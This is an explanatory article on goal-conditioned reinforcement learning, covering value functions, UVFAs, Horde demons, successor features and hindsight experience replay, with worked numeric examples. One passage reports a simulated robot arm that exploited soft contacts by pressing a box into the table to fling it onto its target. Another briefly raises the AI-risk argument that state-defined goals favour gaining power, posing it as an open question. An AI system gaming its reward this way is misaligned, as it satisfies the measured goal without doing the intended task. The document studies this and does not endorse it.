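# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning with target states as goals

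## What is a goal-conditioned agent, and what does it mean to give it a state as a goal?

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent learns to bring about many different outcomes and receives the desired outcome as an input. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on a single task, with a numerical reward as feedback. A robot arm trained this way to move its gripper to one spot above a table learns to reach only that spot. A goal-conditioned arm receives the coordinates of the spot along with its sensor readings, so it should be able to reach a different spot when given new coordinates, with no further training.

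Researchers usually trace goal-conditioned reinforcement learning to a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the field as learning "a single policy for reaching diverse target states", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes it as adding "the ability to command goals to elicit different behaviours". This second definition emphasizes commands rather than target states, and an agent could in principle obey commands well without the commands serving as states to aim for.

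### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action in the current state, then the world enters a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

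In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, for example, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects on a table. The state consists of the angles and velocities of the arm's joints and the positions, rotations and velocities of the objects. An action is four numbers, three for where the gripper should move next and one for the gap between its fingers.

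In symbols, S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s; these probabilities together are the *dynamics* of the environment. The reward is r(s, a). The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less: a reward k steps ahead counts γ^(k−1) times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function estimates how good a state is under a given policy, meaning how much discounted reward the agent can expect from there on:

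V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s and follow π ]

Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards.

In this setting, only the reward defines what the agent is meant to achieve. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use it to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". The agent's input does not specify this goal. As Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the agent normally has no access to the reward function, only to the rewards its own actions produce.

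### Adding the goal

In goal-conditioned learning, the agent receives all or part of its purpose as an input. The designers fix a goal space G, the set of goals the agent can receive. Each goal g in G has a success test f_g(s), which equals 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), so the same network may act differently in the same state when given different goals, and the action-value function becomes Q(s, a, g).

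Andrychowicz and colleagues also assume a map m from states to goals that returns, for any state s, a goal which s satisfies, so that f_{m(s)}(s) = 1. Most of the literature now writes this map as φ and calls its output the achieved goal. If the state is a point (x, y) and a goal is a desired value of x, then m returns the x-coordinate. The assumption is harmless for coordinates. The map matters a good deal for how these agents learn, because it lets a programmer take any recorded state and find a goal that state satisfies.

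The goal changes the reward and leaves the dynamics alone. A box slides across a table in the same way whichever spot the arm is aiming for; the goal affects the box only through the actions the agent chooses. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) writes this out by treating the pair (s, g) as one enlarged state:

p̃((s′, g′) | (s, g), a) = p(s′ | s, a) · 1{g′ = g}

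The first factor describes the environment's ordinary dynamics and does not depend on g. The second keeps the goal fixed for the whole episode (one attempt, from a starting state to a cut-off). A goal-conditioned problem is therefore still a Markov decision process with a larger set of states, so the standard theory still applies. Colas and colleagues instead describe the same structure as a family of decision problems that differ only in their reward functions.

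The physics doesn't depend on the goal, so a recording made while the agent pursued one goal is equally good evidence about any other. Hindsight experience replay, introduced by Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2017, depends on this. Farama's *Multi-goal API*, which documents a common interface for simulated robot tasks, also supports this reuse. It requires every observation to come with the desired goal and the achieved goal, and exposes the reward function so that a programmer can recompute the reward with a different goal.

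Training then maximises expected discounted reward averaged over a distribution of goals, p(g), which the designers also choose. Because this is an average, an agent can score well while doing badly on goals that training rarely sampled.

### What kind of thing the target can be

The most literal way to give an agent a state as a goal is to specify the complete state. Here G = S, the success test is f_g(s) = [s = g] (the square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise), and the map m returns the state unchanged. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a toy version, a row of n bits in which each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular pattern. Exact equality is a reasonable test for bits. For a walking robot, a complete state would include every joint angle and velocity, and Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, note that learning to reach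 such targets reliably is hard. They cite an analysis of one well-known method in which the distance reward depended mostly on the body's position on the floor, and the agent often learned to match that position and ignore its joint angles. They add that people often do not want to specify a complete state anyway. Someone sending a robot across a room cares where it stops, but not how fast its elbow is moving.

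Most experiments use only a few features of the state as the goal. In the pushing, sliding and lifting tasks, the goal is three numbers giving the desired position of the object, and the success test f_g(s) = [ |g − s_object| ≤ ε ] allows a tolerance of ε. In the four-legged walking tasks of *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), the goal is a target for one part of the observation, the torso's (x, y) position, and a run succeeds when the torso comes within 0.5 units of it. The feature can also be something other than a position. The survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) lists a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run at a commanded speed.

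A feature goal is a *set* of states, all those in which the feature has the right value, and the agent may end up in any of them. This is often harmless, but Serris and colleagues describe a humanoid that can arrive at the right spot in a posture from which it cannot easily walk on. A plan made of several successive targets can then fail at a target the agent did reach. For a four-legged "ant", the exact state on arrival hardly matters because its body is stable.

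The third kind of target is an observation, typically a camera image of the scene as it should look. Liu and colleagues report that some systems feed the goal image directly to the network, while more of them first use an encoder to compress the goal image and the current one into short vectors. Since the goal and the current observation are both images, the map m is again the identity. However, an image does not fully specify a state. A still frame does not show how fast anything is moving or what lies behind the box, so several states can match one picture. Two pictures of what a person would call the same situation can also differ in thousands of pixels. Any practical success test on images therefore depends on a judgement, supplied by the encoder or the designer, of which differences matter.

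Some goal-conditioned agents have goals other than states, such as a sentence of instructions or a total reward to aim for. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) represents goals as desired states or observations, which it describes as consistent with most of the literature.

All the tests above check one state at a time, so a goal of this form doesn't specify how the state came about. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' pushing task, the agent learned to press the box into the table, which the simulator's soft contacts allowed, so that the contact forces threw it onto the target. The researchers added a penalty for penetration to the reward. The success test still depended only on the object's position, but the complete reward now also depended on what happened along the way. This is a small example of the difference between goals over states and goals over histories.

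### Two sparse rewards and a corridor

The usual choice is a sparse reward, which depends only on whether the agent has met the goal. Liu and colleagues explain the problem with a reward that rises as the agent gets closer to the target: if the agent must first move away to get around an obstacle, the reward discourages it from doing so. One standard sparse reward gives 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The other gives −1 for every step at which the goal is unmet and 0 when it is met. *ACDC* (2026), on robot manipulation, uses the second version and counts the goal as met when the result is within a set tolerance.

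Take a corridor of cells in a row, with the target 5 steps away and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent walks straight there. With 1 on arrival, the only reward comes on the fifth step and carries four factors of the discount, so the value of the starting cell is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. With −1 per step, the first four steps each land in a cell that is not the target and the fifth lands on it:

−(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −(1 − 0.9⁴)/0.1 = −3.44

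This formula tests the state *after* the action, as the robot experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues do. Their bit-flipping formula tests the state before the action, which would add a fifth penalty in the corridor and make the value −4.10. Papers differ on such details, which makes raw values hard to compare but doesn't change which route is best.

In the first version, the discount gives the agent a reason to reach the goal quickly. Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle about a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping, with no discounting, and never gets any better at it. Without a discount, escaping after five steps earns the same return as escaping after five thousand, so the robot has no incentive to escape faster.

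A value such as 0.656 can also be interpreted as either a measure of how many steps remain or a scaled probability of being at the goal in the future. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) gives both interpretations. They agree in the corridor, where nothing is random, but differ when outcomes are random. A value of 0.656 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive in five steps, or that it has a 65.6% chance of arriving on the next step and otherwise never will.

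### Reaching a target and holding it

Giving an agent a target state as its goal can mean asking it to reach that state once or to stay there. Serris and colleagues contrast a maze, where the task ends when the agent arrives, with balancing a pole, which has to stay upright until the episode ends. The two founding papers made different choices. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained one network to estimate value for every pair of state and goal, and ended the task on arrival. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran every robot episode for 50 steps and counted it as a success only if the object was near the target at the end, within 7 cm for pushing and lifting and 20 cm for sliding. They applied the discount of 0.98 even to the last step, so the values were learned as if the task continued. According to *Reach*, Farama's current documentation for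 a simple task with the same arm, the robot must keep its gripper at the target position indefinitely, and the cut-off at 50 steps is not part of the task.

What this choice does to the values is easy to see in the corridor:

| Reward | Episode ends on arrival | No ending; agent stays at target | No ending; agent passes through and never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at target, 0 elsewhere | 0.656 | 6.56 | 0.656 |
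| −1 away from target, 0 at it | −3.44 | −3.44 | −9.34 |

If the episode ends on arrival, an agent gets the same reward for hitting the target at full speed as for coming to rest there, so it has no incentive to stop. If the episode continues, staying at the target is better than leaving under either reward, and by the same margin, because the two rewards then differ by 1 at every step.

That equivalence fails when episodes can end in other ways. Suppose a pit beside the starting cell ends the episode. Under the first reward, falling in is worth 0 and reaching the target is worth 0.656. Under the −1 reward, falling in gives a total of −1 and walking to the target gives −3.44, so the best policy is to jump into the pit. Designers who use a per-step penalty therefore have to be careful about what else can end an episode. *DISCOVER* (2025) gives −1 per step and also ends the episode at the target,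 which is safe as long as nothing else can end the episode early.

Ending the episode when the agent reaches the goal qualifies the rule that goals don't affect the dynamics. The physics stays the same, but the goal now determines when the episode stops, so Serris and colleagues make the set of terminal states a function of the goal.

Researchers also measure reaching a goal and staying near it separately. For JaxGCRL, a set of simulated goal-reaching tasks, *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) records whether the agent reached the goal at least once in an episode and how long it stayed near it. The new method in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached the goal in 55.4% of episodes on an easy pushing task and spent an average of 297.8 steps of each 1,000-step episode near it. With a humanoid in a U-shaped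 maze, it reached the goal in 8.4% of episodes and averaged 3.6 steps near it. Averaged over only the successful episodes, that is roughly 540 steps for the pusher and 43 for the humanoid. The success rate doesn't measure how long the agent stays near the goal, so the choice between the two figures probably matters when claiming that an agent "has" a state as its goal.

These definitions leave practical questions open. There are far too many pairs of state and goal to learn each value separately, so one network has to estimate them all. An untrained agent almost never reaches its target, so it has to learn from attempts that miss. How do current methods work out which states can be reached from which others, and why do they still fail on distant targets? How does an agent handle a goal, or a pairing of start and goal, that never came up in training, and how completely does a new target redirect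 an agent that has already learned? People writing about the risks of advanced AI often assume agents with goals defined over states, and some conclude that most such goals favour gaining power. Is a robot arm with a target coordinate in its input the clearest existing example of such an agent? Does its network actually pursue the state it receives, and does aiming at a state give it any reason to gain power?

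## How can one network learn the value of every goal?

The simplest way to handle many goals is to learn a separate value function for each one. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) does this with a table. Its algorithm, DG-learning (for "distance to goal"), stores a number DG(s, a, g) for every state s, action a and goal g. The number estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach g from s if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm uses no reward function, and the agent picks the action with the smallest number. That smallest number estimates the *temporal distance* from s to g, which is the number of steps the best policy needs to get there.

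As Kaelbling explains in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper, the algorithm adjusts its estimate each time action a takes the agent from s to s′:

DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s, a, g) + α · (1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The new estimate is the step just taken plus the estimated distance from the agent's new state. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, because the algorithm corrects one estimate using another.

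The update works for any goal, including goals the agent wasn't pursuing. Suppose a robot in a corridor steps right from cell 3 to cell 4, and its table already lists cell 4 as five steps from cell 9 and three steps from cell 1. From that one step, the robot can calculate that going right from cell 3 takes 6 steps if the target is cell 9 and 4 steps if the target is cell 1. Kaelbling's *all-goals updating* makes this correction for every goal after every step. Updating the other goals doesn't help with the current one, but when the goal changes, the agent already knows a lot about the new one. Kaelbling reports that the method needed an order of magnitude less data to learn to reach changing goals than Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning action values.

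The drawback is the size of the table, which has |S|² · |A| entries. Updating all goals takes work proportional to |S| · |A| at every step. A room of 100 cells with four actions needs only 40,000 entries, but the 20-bit version of the bit-flipping problem described earlier has about a million states and needs about 22 trillion.

Kaelbling's remedy was to store fewer goals. She scattered landmarks over the grid and had the agent aim at the next landmark on the way to its goal, so each state needed distances only to nearby states and neighbouring landmarks. This version ran more than three times as fast and learned sooner, but the routes it learned were somewhat longer because the landmarks constrained them.

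### A horde of separate learners

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) replaced the table with many small learners, called demons, running side by side on one robot. Each demon has its own policy, reward, stopping rule and stopping reward, and it learns the value function those four things define. A target state is easy to express as a demon that stops on arrival and gets a stopping reward of 1.

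Only one policy can control the robot at a time, so nearly all the demons have to learn from behaviour that isn't theirs. Learning about one way of behaving from data produced by another is called *off-policy learning*. In one experiment the robot spun left and right at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. When the researchers handed control to each demon in turn, all eight performed close to optimally. One demon's policy was to turn the robot until a proximity sensor on its tail read as high as possible, then stop. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps to become similarly competent, so training the eight one after another would have taken about 200,000.

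In another test, the robot wandered around a pen for about eight and a half hours under random control. A demon trained only on that recording then turned the robot around and drove it straight to a light.

Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops, but each demon had its own weights and learned independently, so computation grows in proportion to the number of goals. A demon for one spot on the floor also learns nothing from the demon for the neighbouring spot, and a goal without a demon has no value estimate. Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018) note in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* that work on all-goals updating had mostly been limited to small problems where every goal could be listed and learned separately.

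### Putting the goal inside the function

For large state spaces, researchers had already replaced tables of state values with a function, often a neural network, that estimates a state's value from its description. The function gives similar states similar values, so it can estimate values for states that were not in its training data. Schaul and colleagues extended this approach to goals with the universal value function approximator (UVFA), a function V(s, g; θ) that uses a single set of weights θ to estimate the best achievable value of state s for goal g. They also define a version with actions, Q(s, a, g; θ).

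"Universal" means that the value function covers every goal in the goal space G. In principle, G could contain regions, combinations of states or arbitrary reward functions. In most of the experiments, each goal was a state, with a reward of 1 for entering it.

They compared two ways to build the function. The direct way is to join the descriptions of state and goal into one long input and pass it through an ordinary network. This *concatenated* architecture can represent nearly anything, but nothing in its design reflects the fact that its input has two parts. The *two-stream* architecture has one network φ that turns the state into a short list of n numbers (an embedding), a second network ψ that does the same for the goal, and a simple function h that combines the two lists into one value:

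V(s, g) = h(φ(s), ψ(g))

Usually h is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Schaul and colleagues report in slides about the work that the two-stream design works better.

When goals are states, φ and ψ process the same kind of input, so they can share their first layers. Schaul and colleagues call this a *partially symmetric* architecture. The two networks can be identical if getting from s to g always takes as long as getting back, as in a corridor but not in a maze with a one-way door.

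### Filling a table of states and goals

The straightforward way to train either architecture is to adjust its weights to reduce the squared error on state-goal pairs whose true values are known. Schaul and colleagues found a faster method for the two-stream design. They write the known values into a table M with one row per state and one column per goal, then train in two stages.

1. Factorise the table. Find n numbers for each row and n numbers for each column such that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list comes as close as possible to the known entry where they cross. This stage ignores what the states and goals look like.
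2. Train φ to output each row's list from the description of that state, and train ψ to output each column's list from the description of that goal.

An optional third stage then adjusts both networks together.

A table has *rank* at most n if n numbers per row and n per column are enough to reproduce it exactly. A table of 1,000 states by 1,000 goals has a million entries, but at rank 7 it takes only 14,000 numbers to describe. Low rank also lets the method fill in missing entries.

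For example, take two rooms joined by a single door, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so a goal k steps away is worth 0.9^(k−1). States A, B and C are 1, 2 and 4 steps before the door, and goals X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3 steps beyond it. Suppose the agent has never tried to get from C to Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| B | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
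| C | 0.656 | 0.590 | ? |

One number per row and one per column is enough here. If φ(A) = 1, the first row gives ψ(X) = 0.9, ψ(Y) = 0.81 and ψ(Z) = 0.729. The first column gives φ(B) = 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 and φ(C) = 0.656/0.9 = 0.729. These numbers reproduce every known entry, and the missing one must be φ(C) · ψ(Z) = 0.729 × 0.729 = 0.531. This matches the true value, since C is 7 steps from Z and 0.9⁶ = 0.531.

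Multiplying a number for the state by a number for the goal works because every route passes through the door. The first number measures how close the state is to the door, and the second measures how far beyond the door the goal lies, so their product gives the value of the whole trip.

Adding a goal W in the first room, one step behind C and five from the door, gives the table a column with values 0.729, 0.81 and 1 for A, B and C. These values rise from A to C, while those in the other columns fall. One number per state can't produce both patterns, so the table needs rank 2. A bigger world with more rooms and corners needs more numbers per state, and each row and column then needs more known entries to determine them.

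Factorising can't help with a goal that has no known entries, because an empty column could hold anything. For such a goal, the method depends on the second stage. If ψ has learned from X, Y and Z that a goal's number shrinks by a tenth for each further step beyond the door, it should output about 0.656 for a new goal four steps beyond the door. The value from C is then 0.729 × 0.656 = 0.478, which is again correct. But this works only if the network has found the right pattern from three examples, which isn't guaranteed.

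### Experiments with known values

In the first experiments, Schaul and colleagues computed the true values and gave some of them to the UVFA as training data. They measured *policy quality*, the discounted reward that an agent collects when it acts on the estimated values, averaged over all starting states and scaled so that optimal behaviour scores 1 and random actions score 0. The agent picks actions with some randomness, favouring those with higher values, so that nearly correct values get partial credit.

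The easiest test resembled the table above. The environment was a grid divided into four rooms, and the input identified each state and goal only by a unique label, so the method could use only the table. Three numbers per state and per goal were enough to draw recognisable maps of value. One of the three seemed to separate the corners from the middle of the rooms, and the other two together seemed to encode which room a cell was in. As the rank (how many numbers were used) increased, the policy became optimal early, while the errors in the values kept shrinking. That makes sense, since an agent choosing between neighbouring cells only needs to know which one is better.

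They then deleted up to about 80% of the entries at random and kept the rank at 7. Policy quality declined gradually but didn't collapse.

Next, Schaul and colleagues tested the UVFA on goals it had not been trained on. The environment was Lava World, a grid with blocks that kill the agent on contact. The UVFA received two pixel grids of a 7 × 7 room, one showing the current state and the other the desired state. Half of all the states, chosen at random, served as training goals and the other half as test goals, while every state appeared as a starting point. With rank 7, the UVFA reached what they call a useful level of quality on the test goals. In a separate test in a three-room Lava World, they kept training on the new goals. The UVFA reached good performance after about 1,000 samples, while an identical network trained from scratch needed about 100,000.

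The two-stage method was also about ten times faster than training everything at once in a two-room Lava World, and up to 100 times faster according to the slides.

In the hardest test, the training goals came from three rooms of the four-room grid and the test goals from the fourth. The UVFA had trained on the fourth room's cells as starting points, so φ had learned something about them, and some of that could carry over to ψ because the two networks shared their first layers. Policy quality on the test goals was 24% ± 8%, clearly better than random but much closer to random than to optimal. Schaul and colleagues nevertheless describe the policy as likely to reach the test goals. It could do so and still score poorly, because randomness in the agent's choices can delay its arrival and discounting lowers the score for arriving late.

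### Learning from experience

A real agent doesn't get a table of true values. Schaul and colleagues tried two ways to do without one.

One was to let a Horde fill in the table. The demons learn off-policy from a shared recording, each for its own goal. Each row of the table is now a recorded moment, each column is a demon's goal, and each entry is that demon's current estimate. The two-stage training then proceeds as before. In a three-room Lava World with 12 demons, the resulting UVFA had a mean squared error of 0.6 on the 12 training goals and 0.4 on 25 goals with no demon. These figures are probably on a rescaled measure, since the values lie between 0 and 1 and always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. They are best used for comparing the two sets of goals. The UVFA did no worse on the new goals, which is encouraging, but its performance on them began to slip when training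 went on for too long. It also needed a minimum amount of experience to approximate the true values well.

Schaul and colleagues also used this method on the video game Ms Pacman, where each goal was to eat one particular pellet and the UVFA received the pellet's position on the screen as two coordinates. They trained 150 demons from the screen image and used 29 of them to build the UVFA. For five other pellets, the UVFA's value maps looked similar to those learned by the pellets' own demons. This was the largest test in the paper, but the evidence for good play is thin because they call the resulting policies "decent" based on preliminary experiments without measurements.

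The other way was to drop the demons and bootstrap the UVFA directly. The algorithm picks a recorded transition (s, a, s′) and a goal g at random and applies a version of Q-learning:

Q(s, a, g) ← α · [ r_g + γ_g · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g) ] + (1 − α) · Q(s, a, g)

Here r_g is 1 if s′ is the goal and 0 otherwise, and γ_g is 0 on arrival, so nothing after the goal counts. This is Kaelbling's update rule with rewards and discounts in place of step counts. Unlike an update to a single table entry, a change to a network's weights moves many estimates at once, including the one on the right-hand side.

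A standard textbook example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that g is unreachable, so every true value is 0, and that, because of how the network shares its weights, it estimates a positive number w for the recorded action in s and 2w for the best-looking action in s′. With γ = 0.9, the update target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. Each update raises w towards the target, which raises the target too. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times its starting value. If the agent tried the best-looking action in s′, it would find that the action doesn't lead to g, and the estimate would fall. But the recorded behaviour may have been aimed at another goal and may never have included that action.

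Schaul and colleagues report that learning tends to become unstable when a UVFA bootstraps and generalises over goals at the same time. Smaller learning rates sometimes help, at the price of slower learning. What they used was a different way of combining the embeddings:

h(a, b) = γ^‖a − b‖

The exponent is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. The output now always lies between 0 and 1, so estimates can be wrong but can't diverge. Because a goal k steps away has a value of about γ^k, the distance between the embeddings is also an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. However, this function can represent fewer patterns of value.

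"Universal Value Function Approximators" tested generalisation in a two-room Lava World of 10 × 10 cells, withholding some fraction of the state-goal pairs from training. After 10,000 updates, policy quality didn't reach 100%, but the UVFA generalised well as long as it trained on at least about a quarter of the pairs. Picking goals at random worked because the environment was small. In a large one, a random goal almost never matches where the agent ended up, and hindsight experience replay later solved this by picking goals the agent had reached.

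### What counted as an unseen goal

The UVFA paper's abstract claims successful generalisation "to previously unseen goals", but the experiments support several claims of different strength. The deletion and bootstrapping tests used unseen pairings of start and goal. The UVFA could learn about every goal from other starts and about every start from other goals, and had to combine what it had learned.

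The test goals in one-room Lava World were new, but most were close to training goals. When half the cells of an open floor are held out at random, the chance that all four of a cell's neighbours are held out too is about 1 in 16. So the network mostly had to fill small gaps between training goals. The Ms Pacman pellets were similar, with the 29 training positions spread over the maze. Only the four-room test used goals in a region where the UVFA had never had a training goal, and the score fell to 24%.

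All of the tests used the same walls, lava and action effects in training and testing, and described new goals in the same format as old ones. They provide no evidence about the different kind of generalisation an agent needs when it moves to a new building.

### Separating the task from the policy

In a UVFA, the goal determines both what earns reward and which policy's value the function estimates, namely the best policy for that goal. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) separates these two roles.

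They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of observable features, such as "picked up a hat" or "picked up a ball", so that a task is just a list of weights w. For a given policy π, let U^π(s, a) be the list of expected discounted totals of each feature. These totals are the policy's *successor features*, and its value on any task follows at once:

Q(s, a) = U^π(s, a) · w

If a policy will collect a discounted total of 2.1 balls and 0.5 hats, its value is 1.6 on a task that gives a reward of 1 per ball and −1 per hat. If these reward weights change, the same totals give the policy's new value without any relearning.

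An agent that knows several policies can score each action under every policy on a new task and take the action with the highest score. When the scores are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as each of the original ones. Borsa and colleagues train one network to output the successor features for any policy, labelling each policy by the task z for which it is best. For a new task w′, the agent can consult the policy the network predicts for w′ itself, as a UVFA would, the policies for its training tasks, or both. Their error bound has one term that grows with the distance between w′ and the nearest z among the policies consulted, and another that grows with the network's errors about those policies. Consulting the policy for w′ itself removes the first term but may make the second large.

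The researchers trained an agent in a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons on just four tasks, each rewarding one kind of object. They then tested it without further learning on new combinations of weights. Some weights were negative, so the agent had to avoid objects it had ignored or had only been rewarded for collecting. All the agents did quite well, but the new method did considerably better than ordinary UVFAs. Consulting the four training policies worked better than relying only on the network's prediction for the new task. That gap nearly closed when the researchers trained the network on a wider range of policies z, which required no new tasks for the agent to practise.

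The goals in these experiments were preferences over events. A target state fits the same formula only if one of the features records arrival at that state. Covering every possible target this way would take as many successor features as there are states.

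## How does an agent learn from episodes in which it missed its goal?

One network can estimate the value of every goal, but it still has to learn from rewards. With a sparse reward of −1 for each step at which the goal is unmet, an agent that never reaches its goal receives −1 at every step, whatever it does. Its recorded episodes then contain no evidence that one action was better than another.

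Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrate this with the bit-flipping problem described earlier. With n bits, an episode lasts n steps, so the agent sees at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ patterns. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, can still solve the task with 13 bits, where there are 8,192 patterns, but it fails on longer rows. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, and the agent will almost never get a reward other than −1. Bonuses for visiting new states, a common remedy for sparse rewards, don't help because the agent already visits many different patterns, and there are far too many to search.

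### Replaying an episode with a different goal

Hindsight experience replay (HER) extracts a signal from the failures. Suppose there are four bits, the agent starts at 0000 and the goal is 1111. The agent ends up at 1010:

| Step | Before | Action | After | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | flip bit 2 | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0100 | flip bit 3 | 0110 | −1 | −1 |
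| 3 | 0110 | flip bit 2 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0010 | flip bit 1 | 1010 | −1 | 0 |

The episode contains nothing useful as an attempt at 1111, but it contains a success if the goal is 1010. From step 4 the network can learn that flipping bit 1 works when the state and the goal differ only in bit 1. After enough episodes like this one, it can learn the general rule of flipping whichever bits differ, which also works for 1111, even though the agent may never have reached it. DQN with HER easily solved the task for up to 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ patterns.

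The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Choose a goal g and a starting state, and run the current policy for one episode with some random noise added to its actions.
2. Store every transition (state, action, next state) in a memory called the replay buffer, along with g and the reward for g.
3. Choose some additional goals g′, usually from among those the episode achieved. For each one, store a copy of the transition with g′ in place of g and with the reward recomputed for g′.
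4. Draw random batches of transitions from the buffer and use them to update the value network and the policy.

Step 3 never alters the recorded actions or their consequences. The original goal also stays in the buffer, and this matters later.

HER needs an off-policy learning algorithm. The agent chose its actions while its input contained 1111. With 1010 in its input, it might have flipped different bits, so the relabelled episode isn't a sample of how the agent behaves when it aims at 1010. Q-learning can still use the episode because its update depends only on what the action did and on the estimated value of the best next action. For example, if the goal is 1010, flipping bit 2 in step 1, as the agent did, leaves it three flips away, whereas flipping bit 1 would have left it one flip away. Once the network's estimates are accurate, Q-learning gives flipping bit 2 a lower value than flipping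 bit 1, even though the episode reached 1010.

In ordinary replay, the recordings come from earlier versions of the policy, which behaved much as it does now. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that HER's data differ much more from what the current policy would do, because HER replaces the goal in the network's input. They list this as an obstacle to combining HER with *multi-step returns*, which speed up learning by adding up several recorded rewards before bootstrapping. Those rewards depend on a sequence of recorded actions that the policy might not have chosen for the new goal.

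### Which goals to replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways to choose the additional goals. The last column shows which goals each way allows for step 2 of the example.

| Strategy | Source of the goals | Possible goals for step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| final | the last state of the episode | 1010 |
| future | k random states from later in the same episode | 0110, 0010, 1010 |
| episode | k random states from anywhere in the same episode | the same three, 0000 and 0100 |
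| random | k random states from all of training so far | anything the agent has ever reached |

They tested these strategies on the simulated robot arm's pushing, sliding and lifting tasks. All except "random" solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. Only "future" came close to solving sliding, and it worked best with k equal to 4 or 8. Performance fell above 8, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute to the shrinking share of stored transitions that keep their original goal. At k = 8, that share is only one in nine.

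Replaying goals from the near future works as a kind of automatic curriculum. Early in training the agent reaches only easy goals, so it learns about those, and the goals it reaches become harder as it improves. But nothing steers this process towards the goals the designers care about. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (Ren, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a box whose targets all lie far from where it starts. The relabelled goals cluster around the start, and practice on them may not help much with the distant targets.

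Ren and colleagues change which goals the agent pursues as well as which ones it replays. Their method picks goals the agent has already achieved that are easy to reach, according to the value network, and close to the real targets, then uses them as the goals of the next episodes. To keep these goals varied, it takes at most one from any recorded episode. They report that this learned from substantially less data than HER on several robot tasks. However, the method measures closeness in a straight line, so a goal just behind a wall would count as close to a target on the other side.

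### Results on the robot arm

The agents in these experiments used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a value network and a policy network that proposes actions. Without HER, DDPG solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states produced some progress on sliding but not on the other two. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

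Those success rates depend on generous tolerances, especially the 20 cm allowed for sliding. Andrychowicz and colleagues drew the sliding targets from a square 60 cm on a side, so an object that always stopped in the middle would count as a success for about 35% of targets. Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that TD3, a later refinement of DDPG, could solve a version of the pushing task without HER if it had about twice as much data. They suspected that the target area was large enough to hit by accident. When they shrank it by a factor of 100, TD3 alone failed and TD3 with HER still succeeded. So on the original pushing task HER may mainly reduce the amount of data needed, but it appears to be essential when the target is small.

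Andrychowicz and colleagues couldn't at first train a policy to lift a box without starting half of the training episodes with the gripper already holding it. Relabelling can't teach an agent to lift a box that never leaves the table, because every achieved goal is then on the table too. They later found that this starting position was unnecessary if they placed some targets on the table and some in the air.

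HER also beat plain DDPG when every episode had the same goal. It learned faster when trained on many goals, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many even when only one matters.

Finally, they transferred the lifting policy from the simulator to a physical robot without further training, using a separate network to find the box in camera images. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained on exact box positions, and small errors in the estimated positions made it fail. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Five trials are very few, and a policy with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

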